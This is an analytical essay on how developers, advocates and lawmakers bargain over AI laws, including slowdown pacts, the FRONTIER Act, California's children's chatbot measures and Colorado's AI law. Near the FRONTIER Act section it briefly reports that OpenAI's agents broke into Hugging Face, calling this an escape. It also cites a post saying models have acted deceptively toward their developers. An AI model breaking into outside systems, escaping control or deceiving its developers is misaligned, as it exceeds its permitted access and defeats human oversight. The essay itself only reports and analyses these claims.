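If inspectors discover a breach early enough for the other developer to speed up again, the cheater gets only 3 units and the honest developer loses only 4. Neither then has a reason to cheat, since keeping the pact brings 10. But neither would slow down alone, because it would still lose 4. Verification can therefore sustain a pact, but the developers first have to agree to one. Agreeing becomes harder with more than two companies, since a single leading developer that refuses to join can undermine the pact for the rest.

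The announcement gave advocacy groups no specific role in the talks, but they could try to become verifiers or push for an agreed event that would trigger a slowdown. The lawmakers insisted that a pact would not replace state, federal or international action, so they were not offering the companies fewer laws in return.

The White House Accord, which came a few weeks later, is much less ambitious. It covers controls and audits, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to slow cutting-edge development, and Trump rebuked him for it on social media. A company considering the lawmakers' pact therefore had to worry about the White House as well as its competitors.

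### Do pledges lead to laws or prevent them?

Voluntary promises can make it easier to pass a law later. Anthropic said SB 53 would write companies' existing practices into law. When a bill does this, legislators can answer complaints about cost by pointing out that companies took it on willingly. The White House Accord suggests that it "may make sense to codify" its recommendations one day.

The accord also made it harder for its signatories, and for the Trump administration, to argue against outside audits in principle. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If Congress considers compulsory audits, the companies can still object to who carries them out, what they cover and what happens if a model fails. But advocates can ask why a company that publicly promised an audit shouldn't be required to undergo one.

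Promises can also take away the pressure for a law, and Eastland suggests the accord was partly meant to do this. She writes that it "seeks to sidestep new government rules". With the midterm elections five weeks away, she cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails.

A promise can leave advocates worse off even if the company partly keeps it. Take the earlier coalition for which a campaign costs 20 units and gives a law of strictness 100 a 40% chance of passing. Without any pledge, the campaign is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to the coalition. Now the developer promises a standard of 30. The coalition expects it to deliver only half of that, so the promise is worth 15. If the promise also reassures legislators, and the law's chance falls to 20%, a campaign would add only

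0.2 × (100 − 15) = 17,

which is less than it costs. The coalition drops the campaign and ends up with 15 units instead of 20.

The promise does damage in this example because legislators trust it more than the coalition does. If legislators were as sceptical as the coalition and the law's chance of passing stayed at 40%, a campaign would add 34 units and the coalition would go ahead with it. Advocates who doubt a pledge therefore have good reason to tell legislators why, and to ask for evidence that the company is keeping it.

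The accord has not stopped the states from pursuing their own rules so far. The emergency shutdown power that Newsom recommended seven weeks after the signing goes well beyond anything the companies promised in Washington. The accord's effect on Congress is harder to judge, because a federal law would have faced serious obstacles anyway. The companies' first deadline is 31 December, just before the new Congress meets. If they miss it, supporters of compulsory audits will have a good argument, and if they meet it, opponents can claim that self-policing works.

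## How can sides with different stakes and different forecasts of risk agree?

Developers and advocates seldom care most about the same clause of a bill. This makes agreement easier, because each side can concede what matters less to it. They also disagree about how dangerous AI models will become, and a well-written law can make use of that disagreement.

### Trading across issues

Suppose a bill has two disputed clauses. From a yearly audit, the developer would lose 20 units and the advocates would gain 50. From a right for individuals to sue, the developer would lose 60 and the advocates would gain 30. If the two sides meet halfway on each clause, the developer loses 40 and the advocates gain 40. Both sides do better if the advocates get the full audit and drop the right to sue, because the developer then loses only 20 and the advocates gain 50.

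To find a deal that both accept, each side has to learn which concessions the other minds least, but neither has much reason to reveal this. A developer that exaggerates the burden of audits may get the advocates to drop the right to sue and accept lower fines in return. The advocates could offer two packages that they like equally and see which one the developer picks. The choice reveals something about the developer's priorities, though a developer that expects another round of talks may choose so as to influence the next offer.

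### Trading on a disagreement about risk

A *contingent term* is a clause that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. For example, a law could require a developer to withhold a model from the public if tests show that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Suppose that if this safeguard took effect, the developer would lose 100 units of value and the advocates would gain 100. If the duty were unconditional, the two sides would have nothing to trade, because the developer would lose exactly what the advocates gained.

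But the developer thinks there is only a 5% chance that a model will trigger the safeguard, while the advocates put the chance at 40%. The developer therefore expects to lose 0.05 × 100 = 5 units from the clause, and the advocates expect to gain 0.4 × 100 = 40. If the advocates give the developer 20 units elsewhere in the bill in exchange for the clause, the developer expects a net gain of 15 and the advocates expect a net gain of 20. If both sides put the chance at 20%, the developer would expect to lose 20 from the clause and the advocates would expect to gain 20, so there would again be nothing to trade.

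In the earlier example of a voluntary standard, different forecasts prevented a deal because they made each side optimistic about its fallback. With a contingent term, different forecasts make each side optimistic about the deal instead.

The advocates should still be careful, because the developer has seen its unreleased models and they haven't. A developer offered 20 will accept only if it puts the chance of a trigger at 20% or less, so its acceptance is some evidence that the advocates' 40% is too high. If that acceptance would lead them to lower their estimate to 10%, they are giving up 20 for something worth 10. A refusal can also be informative. When a company calls a danger far-fetched but demands a lot in return for a clause that would apply only if the danger arrived, it may not believe its own forecast, or it may be afraid that a false alarm would trigger the clause.

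A more serious weakness is that the developer may control the test. Suppose the advocates are right that there is a 40% chance the model will have the dangerous ability, but the developer's test detects it only one time in eight. The safeguard then takes effect 0.4 × 1/8 = 5% of the time. The developer's forecast seems correct, and the clause is worth 5 to the advocates instead of 40. Outsiders can't tell whether the model was safe or the test was poor. So the clause needs an evaluator whom the developer can't fire for detecting the ability, and a definition of the event that two competent evaluators would apply the same way.

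### If-then commitments

AI policy has its own version of the contingent term. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". The paper presents them as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. In its assessment, even the most powerful models at the time were not yet capable enough to pose such risks. Transformer, an AI policy publication, credits the idea to METR (which evaluates AI models), the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and the British government, among others. It treats companies' "responsible scaling policies" as much the same thing.

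When a company adopts an if-then commitment on its own, it chooses both the trigger and the response and can revise them later. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* questions this approach using a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody made that commitment, so nobody broke it, and it is easy to choose triggers in hindsight. But the example shows how people can get used to an event that would once have alarmed them.

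The post also concedes that nobody knows which mitigations would be appropriate. A commitment that specifies the trigger but leaves the mitigations vague only postpones the bargaining until after the trigger is met, when the developer has an expensive model waiting for release.

### Expiry and review dates

Sometimes the two sides can't name an event that would settle their disagreement, but they can agree to review the standard on a fixed date. Each may expect to be proved right by then. Whatever happens by default if nobody acts on that date becomes the fallback for the next negotiation.

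In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have barred certain state laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time as the bar unless Congress renewed them. Both sides would therefore have had something to lose if Congress let the provisions expire. If only the bar on state laws had expired, the advocates could have waited for it to end.

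The length of the term also matters. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whose bill the White House had opposed, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

A review date is weaker, because the old terms continue unless the reviewer changes them. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the successor to the June draft, requires a Commerce Department official to review its size thresholds at least every two years. But the official may only raise them, so a review could release developers from the law but not bring new ones under it.

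### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

Both bills are part of the main attempt at a trade in American AI policy, which would give developers relief from state laws (preemption) and advocates binding federal duties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group on the developers' side, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

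The first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, offered advocates almost nothing in return. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. President Trump then tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge them. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

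If the executive order had stopped states from regulating AI, advocates would have had a worse fallback and developers would have had less need to bargain. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that an executive order alone could not stop them. By June 2026, the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

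In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. Its framework offered protections for children, consumers and people whose voice or likeness AI might copy, but opposed any new federal body to regulate AI (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the framework "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

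### The June draft and the White House's offer

Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came much closer to a real exchange. It would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but still let them regulate how people use them. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft also protected whistleblowers.

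Two software trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Most of the advocates who commented did not support it. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. ARI had already begun running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it gave up too much in return. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

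His complaint makes sense in bargaining terms. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft took many of its safety provisions from laws in California, New York and Illinois. Advocates would have been making concessions to get duties that the largest developers already had, or would soon have, under state law. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" those three laws, but Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalising a state law and preempting it.

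The 203 state lawmakers who wrote to oppose the three-year freeze also doubted that courts would keep it narrow. They predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause to strike down other state measures. A side that can't predict how a judge will read a clause may reasonably demand more in return for accepting it.

Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating a different exchange with senators, according to an Axios report relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The package would block state AI laws for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (a bill against unauthorised digital replicas) and a federal age-verification rule. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the Senate's rejection of the moratorium a year earlier, was working on the text.

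This was a trade across issues, but the gains and losses would have fallen partly on different groups. A child-safety group might have valued the package highly. A group that worried mainly about catastrophic accidents would have lost the state laws it cared about and received little in return. Free-speech groups objected to the online safety measures themselves.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and adds duties for companies with large revenues and development budgets.

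Section 9(b) is what the industry gets from the bargain. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says that the clause is aimed at existing laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, despite the word "new". States would keep their laws on the protection of minors, the use of AI and their own purchases of it.

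In return, large developers would undergo a yearly audit. The largest would also need continuous assessment by a licensed verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order a suspension of the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

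These emergency orders are a contingent term, and the bill limits the developer's control over the test. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry. Verifiers can lose their licence if models they have verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they identified the problem and the developer ignored their advice. But each developer still hires its own verifier and sets the risk thresholds in its own safety framework. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days of a significant change.

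The July bill displaced fewer state laws than the June draft, but its preemption no longer had an end date. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed some of the revisions and objected to removing the end date. Carson also objected that states would lose their powers at once, while a working market of verifiers would take years to develop. In an exchange like this, the side that gives something up first has to trust the other side, or a future Congress, to deliver. He also criticized letting developers make the first decision on whether a dangerous model's benefits justified its release.

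The sponsors presented the bill as a fair exchange. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", and Trahan promised the public independent oversight. A few days later, Trahan's office published praise from nine organisations, which did not include CCIA.

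### The stalled Senate talks

In September the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

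The senators ran into the same weakness as in the 5% and 40% example. A power to block unsafe models is worth much less to advocates if the companies set the passing grade.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee action would have to wait until after the election. The election gave Democrats a reason to wait, since they could hope for a stronger position in January. But the senators also disagreed about the substance, so the election may not have caused the standstill.

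Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, thought part of a deal was already within reach. He said both the large developers and the safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). What developers would get in return was still unsettled.

### From ceiling to floor

On 19 November, 16 days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which spares state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

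A federal floor would take away most of what developers were supposed to get from the trade. They would owe the federal duties and still have to obey every stricter state law, escaping only the weaker ones, which presumably burden them least. At a panel on 1 December, Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wanted a harmonised national approach. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law.

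Those two positions may leave some room for a deal. If the federal standard matched the strictest state law, a floor and a ceiling would have the same effect until a state wanted to go further. Someone would also have to decide which of two differently worded laws was "more protective".

Developers might accept a floor if they expected worse without one. The Democrats also won six more governorships, which gave them 30, so companies could expect more state legislation whatever Congress did. If there were a strong federal law, some states might decide they didn't need their own.

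### Did the election change the terms?

The timing fits the theory that the terms change when both sides can see that their fallbacks have changed. Everyone could see the election result, and the new terms favoured the side whose prospects had improved.

But bargaining theory's prediction is about agreements, and Trahan's outline is only an offer. The election also changed whose consent she needs, because she could hardly get a hearing in a Republican House without a partner like Obernolte but can in a Democratic one. She still needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will be four short, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry". The final terms could therefore move back toward what developers want.

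The terms had also begun to change before the election. The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause between June and July, while Republicans controlled both houses. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited the change to comments from researchers, experts and civil society. The sponsors may already have expected Democratic gains, and an expected election result should affect the terms in advance. But the July bill also dropped the three-year limit, which was not a concession to advocates.

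OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier in July, and Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited the escape when the bill came out. The incident didn't immediately produce a floor, since the bill still had a ceiling. But its effect may have grown over the autumn as more incidents came to light and the companies' executives warned about their models.

Voters may have influenced Trahan in another way. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. If Trahan concluded from this that preemption was unpopular, she could have changed her bill even if her party had won no extra seats.

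She also had to keep her own party united. In June, the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, had said that the original draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 9 November Lieu rejected any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. Nine days later, House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post. In December 2025 he had accepted that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". That position is compatible with treating federal standards as a floor, so his views may not have changed much.

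The election probably explains the timing of Trahan's change to the bill, and why she could consider proceeding without Obernolte, better than it explains the floor itself. Carson had attacked the idea of a federal ceiling in June, five months before the election. Advocates already wanted these terms, and the new majority made it easier for a sponsor to offer them. It would be much stronger evidence if Obernolte, or at least four Republican senators, now accepted a floor. None of the three speakers at the December panel expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

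## How did OpenAI and Common Sense Media settle their dispute over children's chatbots?

Between October 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media fought over a bill, filed rival ballot measures, merged them into one, put the merged measure on hold and ended up supporting the same law.

### A veto and two ballot measures

The dispute began with AB 1064, a California bill that Common Sense Media sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations with them. KQED reported that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, writing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors". *Companion chatbots* (2026), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also quotes his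 promise to work with legislators on a new bill the next year.

Common Sense Media could still return to the legislature, and it announced that it would do so with a stronger bill. It could also go to the voters, who could pass a measure without the governor's signature. On 22 October it filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's wording, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. According to the California Attorney General's official summary, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), the measure would have barred companies from giving children AI products that posed an "unacceptable risk", including certain companion chatbots. It would also have let courts impose new monetary penalties for actual harm to children from AI or social media, and banned smartphones in schools.

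OpenAI filed its own measure on 5 December. It would have required chatbots to tell users under 18 that they were talking to AI, and developers to have a protocol to keep chatbots from promoting suicide, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. SB 243, which Newsom had signed that October, already required much the same. But under the terms of each side's measure, if voters approved both, only the one with more votes would take effect, CalMatters reported. Critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative and thought it was meant to block stronger rules.

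### How a weak measure can be strong leverage

Some invented figures show what such a filing can do. Suppose Common Sense Media's measure is worth 100 units to the group and would cost OpenAI 100, while OpenAI's measure is worth 10 to the group and would cost OpenAI 10. A campaign costs either side 20. With no rival on the ballot, Common Sense Media has a 70% chance of winning. Its fallback is worth

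0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50,

and OpenAI expects to lose 70. Any compromise worth between 50 and 70 suits both sides, if we ignore what it would cost to campaign for the compromise.

Now OpenAI puts its own measure on the ballot. Many voters approve both, so each measure has a 40% chance of taking effect. The group's fallback falls to

0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 − 20 = 24.

OpenAI also has to pay for a campaign, so it expects to lose 40 + 4 + 20 = 64. The bargaining zone now runs from 24 to 64. OpenAI has used a measure that almost nobody needs to lower the midpoint from 60 to 44, which moves the likely terms well in its favour.

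The strength of the threat depends on whether OpenAI would pay to carry it out. In this example, doing so would save the company just 6 units, and Common Sense Media can't tell whether it would go ahead. If the group thinks there is an even chance that OpenAI is bluffing, its fallback is worth 37, the average of 50 if OpenAI is bluffing and 24 if it isn't.

### What each side could see in January

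Either measure needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the ballot. James Steyer, who founded and runs Common Sense Media, said that a quick law from the legislature "would save us a lot of money", according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*. OpenAI could learn from this that the group preferred a law to a campaign, but not how long it would campaign if no law passed.

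Steyer also told KQED that the group's polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections among voters of every party. OpenAI could have checked that with its own poll. The company also faced risks from other proposed ballot initiatives. One would have let a state board reverse OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit, and two others, both filed by a third campaigner, would have created commissions with powers over AI companies. Nothing public shows how much funding these proposals had.

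The lawsuits over suicides gave OpenAI another reason to want a respected partner. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the industry's "societal license to be able to operate". State attorneys general had also been pressing the company. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* reports that they raised the issue of chatbots' conversations with children while reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, and that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, backed AB 1064 soon afterwards.

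The two organisations had also worked together before, on AI guidelines and educational materials. This may have made the talks easier, but neither side has described how they went. Some advocates guessed that OpenAI feared a ban like Australia's, which keeps children under 16 off social media.

### The merged measure

The two sides filed a joint text on 8 January 2026 and announced it the next day as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media dropped its proposed bans on risky products and on phones in schools, along with a new right to sue. OpenAI accepted age checks, yearly independent audits, parental controls and a ban on advertising targeted at children, none of which had been in its December measure. Both sides' opening proposals were therefore far from the worst terms they would accept.

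Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the measure. Legally, though, the text was an amendment to OpenAI's December filing, and the formal proponent was still a lawyer at the firm that had made that filing. OpenAI's side therefore probably had the power to withdraw the measure.

The full text of the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (California Attorney General, 2026) was narrower than the announcement. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risk of "severe harm" to children, defined as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. This definition leaves out psychological harm. The announcement also promised to stop chatbots simulating romantic relationships with children, but the text covered such role-play only if it involved sexually explicit content, told the child to engage in sexual conduct or materially interfered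 with real relationships.

OpenAI already offered some of what the measure required. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in 2025, it announced that parents could link their accounts to their teenagers', switch off the chatbot's memory and receive alerts if their child seemed to be in acute distress. The measure would have made competitors offer similar controls.

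The measure would have changed ordinary state law, not the state constitution. Its text amends the Business and Professions Code, and the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) labels it an "initiative statute". CalMatters mistakenly wrote that it would amend the constitution, and KQED reported that Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, objected to it on the same mistaken ground. CalMatters' article also gives the signature requirement for a constitutional amendment, 874,641. A reprint in The Almanac gives the right figure, 546,651, so CalMatters seems to have had it right at first and wrongly changed it later.

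Padilla's worry that the measure would be hard to change later was still partly justified. Legislators could have amended it only with a two-thirds vote in each house and the governor's signature, and only in ways that furthered its purposes.

### The critics and the pause

In February, two advocacy groups, Tech Oversight California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), wrote to the chairs of the legislative committees that oversee AI. In the letter, which Common Cause (2026) published, they argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from the state's existing consumer protection laws.

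The text supports this only in part. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, and no one could have used a breach of them to bring a claim under the state's unfair competition law. But a child or parent suing as an individual could still have sought damages for actual harm under other state laws. The text contained no such assurance for class actions, in which one family sues on behalf of many.

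LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that CITED's director, John Bennett, also objected to the tactics, complaining that Steyer had negotiated without the groups that had been lobbying alongside him. Bennett said advocates usually file an extremely strong measure and use it to bargain with the legislature. Common Sense Media had filed such a measure in October but traded it away before the legislature had to respond.

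Bennett suspected that OpenAI wanted the two-thirds rule because it would make stronger laws harder to pass later. The rule might not have mattered much for popular changes, since the Senate later passed an early version of SB 1119, with a broader right to sue, by 39 votes to 0, but it could have mattered a good deal for closer votes.

The merger also left less time to collect signatures. Common Sense Media's own measure had received its official title on 26 December, 112 days before the secretary of state's recommended deadline for submitting signatures. The merged measure could not start collecting them until 10 February, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). That left 66 days, so the campaign would have needed more than 8,000 valid signatures a day. Each passing week would also have made it harder for Common Sense Media to return to its original measure if the partnership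 failed.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media then put the campaign on hold in favour of legislation. In March a coalition of critics that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) still asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully, writing that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules." EPIC (2026) reported that at least seven families had by then sued the company over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

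The word "fully" mattered because a paused campaign can start again. While that remained possible, legislators who failed to pass a bill risked a voter-approved law that they would struggle to amend. Backers of a 2018 privacy measure had used a similar threat to get California's legislature to pass a law. It is unknown whether OpenAI or Common Sense Media meant to use the pause this way, but Steyer had said from the start that he would pursue both legislation and a ballot measure.

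The threat also made the legislature look better to the rest of the industry. In April the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed Padilla's new bill unless he amended it. But the chamber called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and preferred it to ballot proposals that would have limited the legislature's role. The Assembly committee found that supporters and opponents of the bill agreed on this point.

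### What the law kept and what it changed

According to the committee, SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill built on the merged measure. Both houses passed SB 1119 on 31 August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. The table compares the law with the two earlier texts, using the official summary for the first text, the full text for the second and the National Law Review's account for Adam's Law.

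| | Common Sense Media's measure, 2025 | Merged measure, January 2026 | SB 1119, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans for minors | No products with "unacceptable risk", including certain companion chatbots | None | None, but default limits of one hour at a time and two hours a day |
| Age checks | None in the summary | Companies estimate users' ages | Companies determine users' ages or give everyone the child protections |
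| Audits | Risk assessments and risk labels, no audits in the summary | Independent audit every year | Independent audit every two years |
| Parental controls | None in the summary | Control over memory, use of data for training and time limits; parents can block under-13s | Control over every default setting; parents can block under-16s |
| Right to sue | For actual harm, with new monetary penalties | Only over duties in the 2025 law | For actual harm from breaches of certain duties |

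The biggest change from January is the right to sue. According to the official digest of the enacted bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue the company. The National Law Review says they can sue over failures in crisis response, default settings, parental controls and several other duties, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. Families can recover actual damages and legal fees. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must be serious.

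The right became weaker as the bill advanced. The April version, analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), and the version before the Assembly committee in July also allowed punitive damages. The National Law Review does not list punitive damages among the final law's remedies.

Families also lost some of their right to minimum damages under SB 243, which entitled anyone injured by a violation to at least $1,000 for each one. SB 1119 replaced SB 243's special duties towards children with its own, and a family suing over the new duties has to prove its actual losses. The merged measure would have kept the $1,000 minimum for the old duties. TechNet had complained that the two laws overlapped, which may be why legislators removed the old duties.

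On most other points the law is stricter than the merged measure. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing any romantic interest in a child, even if it is not sexually explicit. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, while the merged measure set penalties of $1,000 per violation and $10,000 for wilful misconduct.

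The audit terms, by contrast, favored the industry. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's release if that is later, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The industry had wanted fewer audits, and Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, had also recommended a two-year cycle.

### Why did OpenAI support a stricter law?

OpenAI announced its support on the day Newsom signed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*. Support that late is weak evidence that the company had accepted the terms, because it could no longer stop the bill. Forlini's account of OpenAI's earlier talks with the bill's three authors is better evidence that the company had accepted them, or at least preferred shaping the law to fighting it.

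OpenAI's fallback had probably worsened since January. After the 39–0 vote in the Senate, and with a governor who had promised a bill, the company could hardly count on there being no law. Lawsuits had also become riskier for technology firms. Meta and YouTube lost a case in Los Angeles over social media addiction, and in August Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit by several states over harm to children. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had built for teenagers, which may have made complying cheaper.

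Another explanation is that OpenAI would have accepted a right to sue in January if Common Sense Media had held out for it. The public record fits both explanations, because OpenAI's reservation value in September doesn't show what it was in January.

### A gain for children, or a developer writing its own rules?

Supporters of the merger can point out that within five weeks it moved OpenAI from a measure that mostly repeated existing law to one with audits, age checks and limits on advertising. Much of the joint text then became law in SB 1119, which has the same main parts, such as a crisis protocol, a published child safety policy and interface tests with children and parents. Some wording survived almost unchanged, including a rule against chatbots soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

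Newsom had promised to work on a law three months before the merger, so the merger can't explain why there was a law at all. It more plausibly shaped the law's contents and made OpenAI less likely to fight it. Legislators already had a detailed text that OpenAI had publicly endorsed, so the company would have found it awkward to call audits or age checks unworkable.

The critics were right that the January terms suited OpenAI. Children Now, an advocacy group that backed SB 1119, said the initiative "contained numerous loopholes". The legislature later closed some of the gaps the critics had named, most importantly by letting families sue over the new duties. If voters had approved the merged measure, those changes would have needed a two-thirds vote in both houses. The criticism of the deal and the decision to pause it therefore probably helped families a lot.

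But legislators also softened their own bill, so a public process that included every group did not guarantee strict terms. The ban on risky chatbots, Common Sense Media's main demand in October 2025, never came back. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which opposed SB 1119 in April, was still asking in July for changes modelled on a New York bill that drew on AB 1064. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 because it might amount to a ban, so Common Sense Media probably lost little in the legislature by giving up that demand. It may have lost more at the ballot box, because Newsom could not veto a ballot measure.

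## Why did a compromise on Colorado's AI law collapse in 2025 and pass in 2026?

Colorado's legislature passed its AI law in May 2024, and the two sides then spent two years bargaining over how much of it would take effect. In California, by contrast, OpenAI and Common Sense Media bargained before there was a law. Colorado's law covers AI systems that help make important decisions about people, rather than frontier models in particular, so the parties included employers, hospitals and schools as well as technology companies.

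### The 2024 law and its start date

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or SB 24-205, aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required both the developer of a high-risk system and its *deployer*, the business or public body that uses it, to take reasonable care. A deployer could show this by running a risk management programme, assessing the system's impact, and letting people correct their data and appeal to a human where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

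Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, The National Law Review reports. Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, soon promised in a joint letter to revise it. A task force looked for a compromise for about a year, but Rodriguez dropped the resulting bill in spring 2025 because few participants backed it.

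If nobody agreed on changes, the 2024 law would apply in full from 1 February 2026. The next regular session opened on 14 January, less than three weeks earlier, so businesses wanted changes sooner. Polis called a special session for August 2025 and described it as the "last chance" to settle the matter, according to PYMNTS.

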